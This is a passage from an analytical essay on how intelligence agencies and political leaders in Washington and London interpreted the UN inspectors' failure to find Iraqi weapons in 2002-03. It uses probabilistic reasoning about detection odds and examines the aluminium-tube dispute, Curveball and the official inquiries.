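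How plausible such an explanation is after the search depends on how likely it seemed before. On the numbers in the table, finding nothing doubles the probability of a possibility that the search cannot detect. Someone who had given last-minute destruction a 10 per cent chance could now give it 20 per cent, but someone who had given it 1 per cent could go only to about 2 per cent, and would need new evidence to make it their main theory.

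The versions of the claim that Iraq had weapons that were hardest to check were also mostly the least alarming. A stockpile of 500 tonnes could have threatened Iraq's neighbours, but decomposed agents were no danger to anyone. If Iraq destroyed its weapons just before the invasion, it did what the Security Council wanted, although illegally and in secret. Anyone who fell back on one of these versions to defend the original claim gave up much of the reason it mattered.

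Ordinary Americans also disagreed more about explanations than about facts. *Same facts, different interpretations* (Gaines, Kuklinski and colleagues, 2007) surveyed the same people repeatedly as the war went on. Most held similar and fairly accurate beliefs about the facts but interpreted them differently. Arguing about what the inspectors had or hadn't found would not have settled such differences.

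### What a clean visit does to a source

Inspections could also test whether accusers were reliable. Suppose analysts think there is a 70 per cent chance that a defector is telling the truth about a site, and that, if he is, inspectors will find traces of banned work there 60 per cent of the time. If he is lying, they will find none. The chance that he is truthful and the inspectors find nothing is 0.7 × 0.4, or 0.28. The chance that he is lying and they find nothing is 0.3. If inspectors find nothing, the probability that he is truthful should therefore fall from 70 per cent to 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.3), or about 48 per cent, which makes him slightly more likely to be lying than not.

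A 60 per cent chance of finding traces at Curveball's warehouse at Djerf al Nadaf is probably too high, because the alleged accident was so long ago. With a 20 per cent chance, trust would fall only to 65 per cent.

The wall that blocked his lorries' supposed route should have reduced trust in him much more. Suppose a truthful source would get the building that badly wrong, or appear to, one time in ten, while a liar would do so half the time. Trust in him would then drop from 48 per cent to 16. The one-in-ten figure already allows for a small chance that the wall was a fake, as CIA analysts supposed. They were entitled to consider that explanation, but it was unlikely enough that they should still have trusted him much less.

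Analysts who lost trust in Curveball should also have become less confident in other claims that depended on him. Jervis defends the agencies for letting one weak report support another, because several reports that each have some chance of being right can add up to a good case. But by the same reasoning, doubt about one report should lower confidence in the others. Suppose analysts think there is a 30 per cent chance of mobile laboratories even if Curveball is lying. If the inspectors' failure to find germs in the seed warehouse cuts analysts' trust in him from 70 to 48 per cent, their belief in the laboratories should fall from 79 to 64 per cent. If they also think that chemical weapons are 90 per cent likely with such laboratories and 50 per cent likely without them, their belief in chemical weapons should fall from 82 to 76 per cent.

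### Nobody knew the detection probability

All these results depend on *d*, and in 2003 people could only guess at it. Michael Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, thinks this is what is right about the slogan. He was replying to a fellow philosopher, Elliott Sober, who had argued that absence of evidence always counts for something, and that people who deny this must mean it usually counts for very little.

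Strevens discusses an expedition that looks for the fossil of a creature halfway between two known species. Finding one would show that the creature existed, however unlikely the find was. If the expedition finds nothing, everyone can agree that the creature's existence has become less likely. But how much less likely depends on where such animals lived, how often their remains fossilized and whether the expedition dug in the right places, and experts will disagree about all of that. Strevens argues that agreement on the direction of the change is "worthless" without some agreement on its size, because nobody can tell whether the creature never existed or the expedition just didn't look hard enough.

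The dispute over Iraq had the same asymmetry. One shell full of fresh nerve agent would have settled the argument against Iraq, however poor the search had been, but after a clean result each side could still choose its own value for *d*. Formal models have the same difficulty. *Constrained Bayesian Networks* (2017) describes a model of an arms inspection that covers first whether the host country is cheating, and then which method it would probably use. Some of the model's probabilities are "somewhat arbitrarily selected", so the modellers need some way of building confidence in them.

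Strevens admits that his reading leads to the rather extreme conclusion that fruitless searching can never count as scientific evidence that something doesn't exist, unless the searchers have looked everywhere. He set out to interpret the slogan, not to defend it, and he suspects that it goes "a little too far". It goes much too far for a government that has to decide by a certain date, because officials can't wait until everyone agrees on the numbers.

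Being unsure of *d* is also different from knowing that it is zero. For a single search, someone who is unsure should use the average of the values they think possible, weighted by how likely each one is. A person who thought every value from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely would use 50 per cent, and a search that found nothing would then lower a 90 per cent belief to 82 per cent. To justify using a *d* near zero, they would need good evidence that the inspectors were bound to fail.

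The formula also works backwards. An official who was 90 per cent sure in November and 89 per cent sure in March was in effect giving the whole inspection effort a 10 per cent chance of finding the weapons if they existed. A colleague could then have asked him whether he thought the chance was that low, and whether it was as low for a uranium plant as for a cellar full of anthrax.

Some conclusions hold for any sensible estimate of *d*, the chance that inspectors would have found a weapons programme or stockpile if it existed. If *d* was between 80 and 99 per cent for a nuclear programme, someone who started out 70 per cent sure that Iraq had one should have ended up between 32 and 2 per cent sure, below even odds in every case. For large chemical stocks, a *d* between 30 and 80 per cent would have left someone who started at 90 per cent between 86 and 64 per cent, less sure than before but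 still thinking the stocks probably existed. For a few old shells, finding nothing should have made little difference at almost any plausible *d*.

Jervis (2017), in *The mother of all post-mortems*, argues that more inspections could never have shown definitively that Iraq had disarmed. He is right, since *d*, the chance that inspectors would find weapons if they existed, never quite reaches 100 per cent. But inspections could be useful without reaching it. Had a few more months raised *d* for the chemical stocks from 60 to 90 per cent and still turned up nothing, someone who started out 90 per cent sure the stocks existed would have gone from 78 per cent sure to 47 per cent.

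### Was five to one good enough?

Wolf offers a different defence of the people who believed in the weapons. If the odds were about five to one that Iraq had them, he argues, finding none "would hardly provide grounds for faulting the estimate". The less likely outcome sometimes happens, and only repeated mistakes like this on unrelated subjects would show that the forecasters were bad at their job.

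An estimate made at odds of five to one will be wrong one time in six, so one failure proves very little. But officials who spoke of absolute certainty were claiming far better odds. People can also judge a single estimate by examining the evidence behind it, as the Robb-Silberman commission later did. UN inspectors had already tested the odds before the war, though Wolf writes as if the invasion were the first test. After a clean search with a 50 per cent chance of success, odds of five to one should have dropped to two and a half to one, and with an 80 per cent chance they should have dropped to evens.

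The economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2004) in *Unchangeable minds*, thinks a fair observer would have gone further and concluded before the war that Iraq probably had no usable weapons. He had expected hidden weapons himself until late 2002. He changed his mind because Iraq let the inspectors in, declared that it had no weapons and gave in, after short delays, to each new demand from Washington and London. This behaviour was also evidence, because a government with large stocks to protect would have been less likely to act this way, though how much less likely is debatable. One reader objected that Iraq had intimidated its scientists and had still not explained what happened to its old stocks.

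Quiggin also argues that the first days of the invasion practically settled the question, because Saddam Hussein would have used chemical weapons if he had had any. This is another argument from absence, and a weaker one than he supposes. As another reader pointed out, Iraq had large stocks of chemical weapons during the 1991 war and did not use them. Quite possibly it would not have used them in 2003 either, so the lack of chemical attacks is poor evidence that it had no such weapons.

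A believer could also have accepted every one of these reductions and still wanted war. Wolf points out that a government can err by invading a country that has no weapons or by leaving alone one that does. Suppose someone thinks the second mistake is ten times as bad as the first. If they can only invade or leave the country alone, they should choose war whenever the probability of weapons is above 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. Even a fall from 90 per cent to 31 would not change their decision. But in March 2003 governments could also have let the inspectors go on searching. Waiting had drawbacks, including the expense of keeping an army in the Gulf, but it would have raised *d*. It was most useful to people whose minds a better search could still have changed.

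## How did the intelligence agencies treat the inspectors' results?

The American and British intelligence agencies never formally reassessed their view of Iraq's weapons while the inspectors were there. They assumed Iraq was hiding things, so they gave little weight to searches that found nothing, and sometimes took them as a sign that Iraq was good at concealment. They also gave little weight to the inspectors' findings about the aluminium tubes Iraq had bought, even though the inspectors had evidence of what the tubes were really for.

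### What were the tubes for?

The tubes Iraq was trying to buy in 2001 were 81 millimetres across and made of a very hard aluminium alloy called 7075-T6. According to the press investigation *Alluminium tubes*, Iraq planned to buy 60,000 of them from Hong Kong. The agencies obtained samples from an intercepted shipment.

CIA analysts thought the tubes were rotors for gas centrifuges. A rotor is a cylinder that spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms move outwards, away from the lighter ones a bomb needs. The US Energy Department, which has the government's main nuclear expertise, thought Iraq wanted the tubes for the Nasser 81, an artillery rocket it already made.

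Both sides agreed that Iraq could turn the tubes into rotors but disagreed about whether it meant to. Jervis (2010) notes in *Why Intelligence Fails* that people in the dispute sometimes blurred the two questions. The table sets out the main arguments, most of them from the Robb-Silberman commission's *Case Study*.

| Feature | The case for centrifuges | The case for rockets |
|---|---|---|
| Alloy | Rockets did not need such a strong material. | Fourteen other countries had made rockets from it. Iraq had declared in 1996 that it did so too. |
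| Dimensions | They resembled two old centrifuge designs, known as Beams and Zippe. | They were exactly those of the Nasser 81, including the thickness of the walls. For a centrifuge, the tubes were too narrow and their walls too thick. |
| Precision | Iraq demanded more than a rocket needed. | It demanded less than it had for its earlier centrifuges. Inexperienced engineers often ask for too much precision when they copy a weapon. |
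| Price | Iraq paid up to $17.50 a tube, so the purchase must have been important. | An American manufacturer quoted $19.27 for a less precise tube. |
| Secrecy | Iraq bought through intermediaries. | Sanctions also barred it from importing tubes for rockets, and it used front companies even for legitimate goods. |

The CIA's best argument was that Iraq would build what it could, even if the design was poor. Aluminium rotors were the only kind it had ever made without much foreign help. The Energy Department replied that nobody had got the Beams design to work beyond a pilot plant. Its Oak Ridge laboratory found that Iraq would need 10,000 to 14,000 machines built from these tubes to make enough uranium for one bomb a year. The centrifuge Iraq had developed with German help before the 1991 war was four to five times as effective.

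In June 2001 the CIA wrote that the aluminum tubes' dimensions "match" the Zippe centrifuge design. Brookings' *Technical Difficulties* reports that a later Senate investigation found they did not match any version of it.

CIA analysts became more confident that the tubes were for centrifuges because the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, which had the government's experts on conventional weapons, told them that the tubes were a poor choice for rockets. But the center's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the Nasser 81, although the Energy Department had published them in August 2001. They also had not checked how precisely the Italians made the Medusa, the rocket that Iraq had copied. A CIA officer suggested getting the Medusa's specifications, but in early September 2002 the CIA rejected the idea because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

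The CIA also treated test results unevenly. In an early test, a tube spun successfully at 60,000 revolutions a minute, and the agencies reported this in the October estimate. In January 2003 the CIA's contractors tested tubes at higher speeds, and the results seemed to show that the tubes were too weak. The CIA objected that the contractors had not distinguished failures of the tubes from failures of the test equipment. The contractors then sent a "correction", which the CIA took as proof that the tubes could survive 90,000 revolutions a minute. The CIA's objection may have been sound, but the Energy Department did not believe the corrected figures.

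The commission thought the agencies should have reached the right conclusion about the tubes. They could have found out whether the tubes fitted a rocket by looking up the rocket's specifications, without guessing what Saddam Hussein intended.

### Iraq's explanation as a "cover story"

Iraq said the tubes were for rockets. The Army's analysts called this "a poorly disguised cover story" and reasoned that Iraq was telling it because Iraq knew outsiders had discovered its nuclear plans. The CIA also told senior officials that Iraq had invented the rocket story to disguise the tubes' real purpose. The CIA suggested that Iraq might be exploiting press reports that the American agencies disagreed.

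Iraq's claim that the tubes were for rockets was weak evidence, like its other denials, but it could not count as evidence *for* centrifuges. The agencies could also check part of the claim. Iraq had told the IAEA about the rocket and its alloy in 1996, five years before the Americans heard of the tube order. For the rocket to be a cover, Iraq would have had to choose centrifuge rotors to fit a rocket it already had, and accept a much worse centrifuge.

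After inspectors checked the tubes, ElBaradei reported in March 2003 that there was no evidence Iraq wanted them for anything except rockets (Arms Control Association, *Iraq Intelligence Failures*). Jervis adds that inspectors had seen Iraq using such tubes as rocket parts, though it is unclear how much detail the CIA received. The CIA and the Army's analysts did not change their view.

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group concluded that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes. Iraqi engineers' rockets scattered too widely and their boss wanted quick results, so they tightened some of the tubes' specifications and hoped that this would help. The CIA had reason to find the precision odd, because the group also learned that Iraq had accepted cruder home-made tubes for the same rockets shortly before the war. By March 2005 the CIA's analysts had accepted the rocket explanation,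 but the agency had still not published a correction.

### "Well hidden"

The agencies also treated failed searches as evidence of concealment. In a memorandum for a senior policymaker, the CIA said that Iraq's mobile biological plants were "well hidden" and that it was stepping up its own efforts to find them. It based the claim that they were well hidden on UNSCOM's failure to find them in the 1990s, but anyone who accepted that argument could apply it to Blix's inspections too. The commission remarked that the analysts seemed never to have considered that UNSCOM had found no plants because there were none.

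Even Iraq's decision to let the inspectors back in did not count in its favour. According to Jervis, the American agencies judged that Saddam Hussein had agreed partly because he was confident he could hide his weapons from the inspectors. That was possible, but a leader with nothing to hide would also have had reason to agree.

In November 2002 the agencies wrote that they had "almost no information on the size, composition, or location" of Iraq's chemical stockpile and had not identified the main factories. In December the CIA reported "low confidence" in its ability to monitor the chemical programme, which it attributed to Iraqi security and deception. Yet in January 2003, while inspectors were working all over Iraq, the agencies repeated in another National Intelligence Estimate that Iraq had 100 to 500 tonnes of chemical agent. In February the CIA listed 21 biological agents that it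 thought Iraq could use.

The nuclear specialists at WINPAC, the CIA's centre for weapons intelligence, told the Robb-Silberman commission that they could not imagine having concluded that Iraq was *not* rebuilding its nuclear programme. They said it would have taken specific information from a reliable and very well-placed human source. No soil sample, seal or purchasing record from the IAEA could meet that standard. The CIA was unlikely to find such a source, because after 1998 it had no agents of its own in Iraq reporting on these weapons.

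### More pictures, more lorries

The agencies' claim that Iraq had started making chemical weapons again rested mainly on satellite pictures of lorries. *Case Study* reconstructs the argument:

1. In the 1980s and the 1991 war, a distinctive tanker lorry, the "Samarra-type", had regularly accompanied shipments of chemical weapons.
2. In 2002 satellites photographed such lorries at ammunition depots, so Iraq was probably moving chemical weapons there.
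3. The lorries made many trips, so the army must already have received chemical weapons.
4. To supply the army, Iraq must have made new ones within the past year.

If the second step was wrong, the third and fourth had no support. A tanker might have been carrying water or standing by in case of fire. Jervis points out that ordinary munitions also need safety precautions, and that if Iraq had stopped making chemical weapons, it would have had to find another use for these tankers.

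The apparent rise in traffic may only have been an effect of analysts having more satellite pictures. Until 2000 the satellites had mainly supported the pilots patrolling the no-fly zones, the parts of Iraq closed to Iraqi aircraft. Officials then decided to watch suspected weapons sites more closely, and coverage of these sites more than doubled between 2001 and 2002. It expanded again in March 2002.

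Analysts could have tested whether lorry traffic only appeared to rise because satellites were photographing more often, by counting lorries only at sites that had been photographed regularly all along. They had no earlier level of traffic to compare with at the other sites, including the Al Musayyib barracks, which was central to the argument. But the analysts did not know how much the coverage had changed, because the people who ran the satellites had not explained it properly. After the war, the agency that interprets satellite pictures looked at Al Musayyib again and concluded that the activity had been ordinary maintenance and supply. Blix had suggested a similar explanation for another depot in February 2003.

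### Who had to prove what?

The Security Council had put the burden on Iraq to prove that it had met its obligations, and the US government took the same position. The Robb-Silberman commission found that intelligence analysts had applied the same burden of proof when judging whether Iraq actually had WMD. In its twelfth conclusion, the commission wrote that they "skewed the analytical process by requiring proof that Iraq did not have WMD". An analyst could correctly have reported both that Iraq had failed to account for its anthrax and that there was little evidence it still had any.

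The thirteenth conclusion is that analysts did not question their basic assumptions and tended to discount evidence that contradicted those assumptions. Examples include the evidence about the aluminum tubes and the wall at Curveball's site.

The commission also criticised the people who gathered the intelligence, finding in its fifth conclusion that they had absorbed the analysts' view and developed "tunnel vision". One of the human sources who denied that Iraq still had banned weapons explained that Iraq would never admit to having none, because doing so would be suicidal in the Middle East. Intelligence officers tended to dismiss such denials as disinformation, and did not always pursue people who might have offered a different view. They were often instructed to look for information that would support what the analysts already thought.

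Analysts saw many reports of weapons and few denials, partly because their colleagues had been looking for reports of weapons and discarding denials. This made the evidence look more one-sided than it was.

In 12 years, the American agencies produced no paper on whether Saddam Hussein might have destroyed his weapons, for instance to get rid of the sanctions. The official responsible for joint estimates on the Middle East said it would have been very hard to publish the idea even as a "red team" exercise, in which analysts deliberately argue against the accepted view. The commission did not think such a paper would necessarily have led to the right answer. But policymakers would have known there was another possibility, and analysts would have had a reason to look harder at their evidence.

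### How far did the dissenters go?

Three agencies disagreed with parts of the October 2002 estimate. None of them disputed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

| Agency | What it disputed | What it still accepted or left open |
|---|---|---|
| State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research | That the evidence showed a revived nuclear programme, and that the tubes were for centrifuges | Iraq might be making "at most, a limited" effort to rebuild the programme |
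| Energy Department | That the tubes were for centrifuges | Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme |
| Air Force intelligence | That Iraq's new small drones were probably meant to spread biological agents | The drones could do so, but were mainly for reconnaissance |

The State Department's analysts went furthest on the nuclear question, but even they did not say that Iraq had no programme.

The Energy Department rejected the main evidence for a nuclear programme but still accepted the conclusion. It relied instead on Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and other equipment, its efforts to keep its nuclear scientists together, activity at suspect sites, and the reports about uranium from Africa. The department conceded that nothing tied the magnets to nuclear work. Jervis writes that a technical failure kept the department from receiving a CIA cable that discredited the uranium reports. But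 one of its analysts gave the commission another reason for its position, saying that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and deny that Iraq was rebuilding its programme. He also said that nobody had pressured the department.

This mattered because the department's experts were best placed to challenge the CIA on centrifuges. A policymaker who read that they disagreed about the tubes but agreed about the programme could easily have decided that the tubes were a side issue. By Jervis's account, George Tenet, the CIA's director, did not know about the dispute until the agencies were writing the estimate.

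### Would better analysis have given the right answer?

Jervis argues that the agencies believed in the weapons mainly because the idea was so plausible. Iraq had made such weapons before, had the money and the scientists to make more, and had no other obvious reason to obstruct inspectors. In his view, the analysts' worst mistake was not realising how much they were relying on this general picture. As a result, they did not tell their readers how little the new reports added to it.

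He thinks a careful estimate would have been that Iraq probably had active programmes and a small stockpile, but with a great deal of uncertainty. He says the evidence would have been enough to win a civil suit against Saddam Hussein but not to convict him of a crime. Better methods would have made the agencies less certain without reversing their judgement.

Jervis also criticises the agencies for neglecting negative evidence. In early 2002 the CIA told its officers around the world to look for information about Iraq's weapons. He thinks officers were unlikely to report that a well-placed source had seen nothing, and that any such report would probably not have reached the analysts. When the Senate later asked for this kind of evidence, the agencies struggled to produce it because they could not easily find it in their files. British intelligence had been more careful during the Second World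 War. When it heard of a new German weapon, it asked its other agents neutral questions so that they would not know what it expected to hear.

Jervis recommends that analysts ask what else they should see if a claim is true. If Iraq was producing germs in lorries, for example, it should have been taking safety precautions around them, and analysts should have noticed that there was no sign of any. Many Iraqi scientists whom the agencies approached denied knowing of any weapons programmes. They might have been lying, or unaware of a secret programme run by others, but Jervis argues that the estimate should at least have mentioned their denials.

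Jervis's defence of the analysts works better for chemical and biological weapons than for nuclear ones, because the IAEA's results should have led analysts to think that Iraq probably had no active nuclear programme. Jervis thinks the CIA would have been much less certain about the aluminium tubes if someone else had been in charge of the subject. One analyst, who had worked in the enrichment industry, quickly decided they were for centrifuges, and his superiors passed his conclusion on to policymakers before the other agencies had examined the tubes.

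### Did anyone change their mind?

The official inquiries record no general change of view by the American or British agencies before the invasion. In Washington, the two sides in the dispute over the tubes continued to disagree after the inspectors reported.

The CIA did retreat on a smaller point after checking an Iraqi explanation, though not because of the inspections. In October 2002 the agencies had written that Iraq's attempt to buy mapping software covering the United States "strongly" suggested that it was considering drone attacks there. The Iraqi buyer said he had ordered the maps by mistake, along with some autopilots. A CIA analyst thought he was lying, because the supplier's website did not offer the two together, but then found that an earlier version of the site had done so, as the buyer had described. By early March 2003 the CIA was telling policymakers that the purchase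 might have been inadvertent.

The CIA also withdrew three reports about uranium from Niger after the IAEA had exposed the documents as forgeries. It did so in early April 2003, when American troops were already in Iraq.

In Britain, the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC) never examined the hypothesis that Iraq had no banned weapons. The Iraq Inquiry concluded that the committee should have reassessed its judgements after the inspectors' report of 14 February 2003 or, at the latest, after their report of 7 March. Jervis recounts that Robin Butler's earlier review also found it "odd" that British intelligence took so little interest in the inspectors' results. British intelligence had much to recheck, because it relied on five human sources, none of whom claimed first-hand knowledge of the weapons programmes.

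Analysts may have shown little interest partly because they thought the inspectors had not yet been to the right places. Jervis suspects that people in the agencies also stopped examining the evidence with much care once they saw that their governments were committed to removing Saddam Hussein and understood that a new assessment would be unwelcome. He offers little direct proof beyond the CIA supervisor's remark that war was coming whatever Curveball had said. The Robb-Silberman commission found no evidence that political pressure had altered the agencies' judgements, and every analyst it asked denied that it had. This does not rule out Jervis's explanation, because analysts who never reopened a question would have had no altered judgement to report.

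## How did political leaders answer the inspectors, and did the findings matter to them?

American leaders argued that nobody should expect inspectors to find weapons Iraq was hiding, and that Iraq had to prove it had none. Tony Blair told Blix much the same in private. Most of these leaders probably believed Iraq had the weapons. But by the end of January 2003 Washington had set a tentative date for the invasion, and inspection reports that found no weapons seem to have had little chance of stopping it.

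### "False comfort"

On 26 August 2002, three months before the first inspection, Cheney told a veterans' convention that the inspectors' return "would provide no assurance whatsoever" that Iraq was complying with UN resolutions, and that there was "a great danger that it would provide false comfort". He argued from the history of the 1990s (White House, *Vice President Speaks at VFW 103rd National Convention*, 2002). In the spring of 1995, he said, inspectors were about to declare that they had fully accounted for Iraq's chemical weapons and longer-range missiles. Then Hussein Kamel defected, which Cheney took as a reminder that defectors had often revealed more than inspectors.

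Cheney's warning was fair for weak inspections, since mistaking a poor search for a good one may be worse than not searching. But he was discounting results that did not exist yet, and he did not distinguish between a store of germs and a uranium plant. He also named Kamel among the defectors whose testimony, he said, showed that Iraq had resumed its efforts to get nuclear weapons. Kamel was long dead and could not have known what Iraq was doing in 2002.

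Cheney's speech went further than official policy. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, wrote in her memoir that Bush asked her to call Cheney afterwards and tell him that the president had not yet decided.

### How an empty search became evidence

Less than a week after inspections began, the White House was playing down what they could achieve. On 3 December, in remarks published by Leading to War (2002), Rumsfeld repeated Bush's statement from the day before that inspectors had neither the duty nor the ability to uncover weapons in an uncooperative country, and that their job was to confirm that Iraq was disarming voluntarily.

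On 15 January 2003, six days after Blix told the Security Council that he had found no "smoking gun", Rumsfeld said that the lack of new evidence "could be evidence in and of itself of Iraq's non-cooperation". The Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing 15 Jan Rumsfeld And Gen. Myers* (2003) shows that he had just accused opponents of war of having an argument ready for either result. By his account, they would say that there was no case for war if inspectors found nothing, and that inspections were working and deserved more time if they found something. His own position had the same fault, because a find would have put Iraq in breach and the absence of one suggested that Iraq was not cooperating.

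Rumsfeld said that the inspectors' failure to find evidence "could be" a sign of non-cooperation, rather than of weapons. He argued that Iraq had designed its programmes to continue during inspections and was skilled at denial and deception. If that was true, a search that found nothing would reveal little, but it would still not count against Iraq.

Powell made a similar argument to the Security Council on 5 February, using recordings and satellite pictures. "Inspectors are inspectors; they are not detectives," he said (White House, *U.S. Secretary of State Colin Powell Addresses the U.N. Security Council*, 2003). He showed munitions bunkers at Taji that were clean by the time inspectors arrived, and described "house cleaning" at close to 30 sites just before inspections resumed. He conceded that "we don't know precisely what Iraq was moving".

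Powell also played an intercepted message of 30 January, in which Republican Guard headquarters told an officer to clear out scrap and abandoned areas and make sure they held no forbidden ammunition. Powell took this as an order to hide evidence, after which inspectors "can look all they want, and they will find nothing". But as he had just told the Council, Iraq had promised on 20 January to search for more of the empty chemical warheads, and a government keeping this promise would have sent much the same order. Headquarters also told the officer to destroy the message, which is harder to explain innocently.

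Powell did not persuade most of the Security Council. On the day Powell spoke, Cirincione (2003) wrote in *Powell Proved Deception, But Not Imminent Threat* that most countries had listened for new evidence of an urgent danger and heard none.

### Blair and Blix

The Iraq Inquiry's *Iraq WMD assessments, October 2002 to March 2003* records Blix's meeting with Blair the next day. Blix warned that his next report might have to say that inspectors "had not found any WMD", and that it would be paradoxical to go to war over what might turn out to be very little. Blair replied that "if Saddam had no or little WMD he should prove it". David Manning, Blair's foreign policy adviser, added that if inspectors had difficulty finding chemical and biological weapons, "this was because Saddam was not co-operating".

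Blix and Blair spoke again on 20 February. Blix said that perhaps there was not much in Iraq after all, and that it would be "paradoxical and absurd" for 250,000 men to invade and find very little. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Blair answered that "our intelligence was clear that Saddam had reconstituted his WMD programme". By his own account, Blix also said that he still tended to think Iraq was hiding weapons, but that he needed evidence. He added that intelligence had produced results for inspectors at only three sites. Blair could have taken this as a reason to doubt the intelligence, but he relied on it to answer Blix.

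On 18 March Blair asked Parliament to support the war, telling MPs that when inspectors left Iraq in 1998, they had "left unaccounted for 10,000 liters of anthrax", along with much else. An opinion article from Common Dreams (2015) contrasts this with Blix's warning a month earlier about unaccounted-for items, that one "must not jump to the conclusion that they exist". Blair's words "unaccounted for" were accurate, but later in the speech he drew the conclusion Blix had warned against, calling it "palpably absurd" to claim that Saddam Hussein had destroyed the weapons on his own initiative.

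### Cheney's answer to ElBaradei

ElBaradei reported on 7 March that he had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. Asked about this nine days later on Meet the Press (2003), Cheney replied, "I think Mr. ElBaradei frankly is wrong." His reasons were that the CIA and other agencies disagreed with the IAEA, and that the IAEA had "consistently underestimated or missed" what Iraq was doing.

The IAEA had missed Iraq's programme before 1991, but Cheney left out its success in dismantling it afterwards. In the same answer, he recalled that officials had told him before the Gulf War that Iraq was eight to ten years from a bomb, when it was really within one or two. If one bad mistake in 1990 made the IAEA unreliable in 2003, the American agencies, including the CIA, were unreliable as well. Cheney did not mention any error in the inspectors' recent work, such as a site they had missed or a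 sample they had misread.

### Two burdens of proof

Resolution 1441 put a legal duty on Iraq to account for its weapons, and Iraq could breach that duty without having any. Whether the weapons existed was a question of fact, and a legal rule cannot settle a question of fact. The American and British case often ran the two together:

1. Iraq had to account for its old weapons.
2. It had not done so.
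3. It was therefore in breach of its obligations.
4. It therefore still had the weapons.

Blix's reports gave a good deal of support to the premises of the political leaders' argument, but not to their conclusion that Iraq still had banned weapons. Iraq's failure to account for the weapons made it somewhat more likely that it had them, because a government that could easily prove its innocence would presumably have done so. But Iraq might also have destroyed the weapons and been unable to prove it.

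On 15 January, Rumsfeld said Iraq had to prove that it was disarming and "to show the inspectors where the weapons are", which a country with no weapons could not do. His wording shows how easily the legal duty to prove disarmament turned into a claim that Iraq had weapons. *Rumsfeld Says Iraq Must Prove It Has No Outlawed Weapons* (2003), from the US government's news service USINFO, summarised his position as a demand that Iraq prove a negative. Squassoni calls proving a negative "logically impossible", which goes too far, because the IAEA had come fairly close to it on the nuclear side. It was much harder for chemical and biological weapons. In January 2003 the White House cited South Africa, Ukraine and Kazakhstan as models of cooperative disarmament. Squassoni points out that Ukraine and Kazakhstan had inherited Soviet weapons and may never have wanted any of their own.

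Some supporters of the war separated the question of whether Iraq was cooperating from the question of whether it had banned weapons. In *Powell's U.N. Speech*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Phillips (2003) argued that Powell had to prove only that Iraq was not cooperating. This is a defensible reading of the resolution. But the public case for war was that Iraq was dangerous, and a country is not dangerous merely because it has failed to document the destruction of its weapons.

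The White House also put Iraq's intentions ahead of the wording of the resolution. On 24 January, a reporter asked whether an Iraqi refusal amounted to a material breach. According to the White House's *Excerpts from the Press Briefing by Ari Fleischer, January 24, 2003* (2003), the president's spokesman answered that the president did not see this as a "lawyerly matter" but as a practical question of whether Saddam Hussein intended to disarm. Inspectors could check buildings and records, but they could not measure his intentions.

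France and Russia answered the legal and factual questions separately. In a memorandum of 24 February, which the Arms Control Association summarises, they agreed that Iraq's cooperation was not yet "fully satisfactory" and that inspections could not go on for ever. But they also said there was "no evidence" that Iraq had banned weapons, and concluded that it was too early to use force.

### Did leaders believe what they said?

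Private documents are the best evidence that British leaders believed Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. On 23 July 2002, Blair met senior ministers and officials to discuss Iraq. The minutes, *The Secret Downing Street Memo* (Rycroft, 2002), record that the head of the armed forces asked what would happen if Saddam Hussein used such weapons on the first day of the war. He would have had little reason to ask that in a secret meeting if he had thought there were none. In February 2003, MI6 told its best sources that a "major find in the next two weeks" was of the utmost importance, and asked them to find out where Iraq was hiding materials or papers. The Iraq Inquiry attributes the certainty of British ministers partly to an "ingrained belief", which even Blix partly shared, that Iraq had kept chemical and biological weapons.

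Sincere belief in the weapons does not explain why leaders were so certain, or so incurious about the inspections. According to the Associated Press (2010), Blix later told the British inquiry that people who were "100 percent certain" the weapons existed had "less than zero percent knowledge" of where they were. If officials had wanted to find out whether they were right, the inspectors were their best means of doing so.

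Robert Kelley, an American who was a senior analyst on the IAEA's Iraq team, recalls in *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors* that he asked a contact at the US mission in Vienna why the team's findings were not reaching policymakers in Washington. The contact advised him to give up, because "they don't want to hear what you have to say". Kelley was defending his own work two decades later, and he could only guess who "they" were. But his account is consistent with the leaders' public replies, which dealt with the inspectors' reputation and Iraq's cunning, and seldom with what the inspectors had examined.

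### Did leaders distort the intelligence?

In an essay for FPRI, an American foreign policy institute, the political scientist Joshua Rovner argues that political leaders influenced the intelligence on Iraq, mostly by indirect means. Until the summer of 2002, he writes, analysts suspected that Iraq had kept some weapons but were candid about how little they knew. Then policymakers kept asking the same questions, which told analysts what answers they wanted. The published version of the October estimate left out phrases such as "we judge" and played down disagreements between agencies. In London, an official in the prime minister's press office wanted the government's paper to stress its secret sources, writing, "The more we advertise that unsupported assertions…come from intelligence, the better."

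Rovner also explains why the inspectors' results had so little effect on the agencies. The agencies had committed themselves by publishing their estimates in the autumn, and revising them a few months later would have meant publicly admitting they had been wrong.

The main objection to blaming political pressure is the Robb-Silberman commission's finding that no analyst had changed a judgement because of it. The chronology gives this finding some support, because pressure in the summer of 2002 can't explain two mistakes that began earlier. The CIA had decided by June 2001, before the September 11 attacks, that Iraq's aluminium tubes matched a centrifuge, and Curveball's reports had begun in 2000.

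But *Wilful Blindness or Blissful Ignorance?* points out that neither the commission nor the Senate committee's July 2004 report examined how policymakers had used the intelligence. The committee did not publish its report on officials' public statements until 2008. An official can mislead the public without changing any analyst's mind, as Cheney did when he cited a long-dead defector as evidence of a current nuclear programme.

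Robert Jervis also argues that if political pressure had determined the agencies' conclusions, they would have given way on terrorism too. The administration wanted the CIA to affirm that Saddam Hussein had links to terrorism, and the CIA refused. Daniel Nexon, quoting Jervis in Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* (2012), replies that officials resist selectively, where they think they can win. This is plausible, and it would make the CIA's resistance on terrorism compatible with pressure over weapons, but it is not evidence of such pressure.

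Nexon also quotes Paul Pillar, a former senior intelligence official, who says that Democrats in Congress, not the White House, requested the October 2002 estimate. Neither Bush nor Rice read all of it at the time, and the campaign to sell the war had begun before the agencies wrote it. This makes it less likely that the White House ordered a false estimate, and suggests that the estimate had little to do with the decision to go to war.

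### Had Washington already decided?

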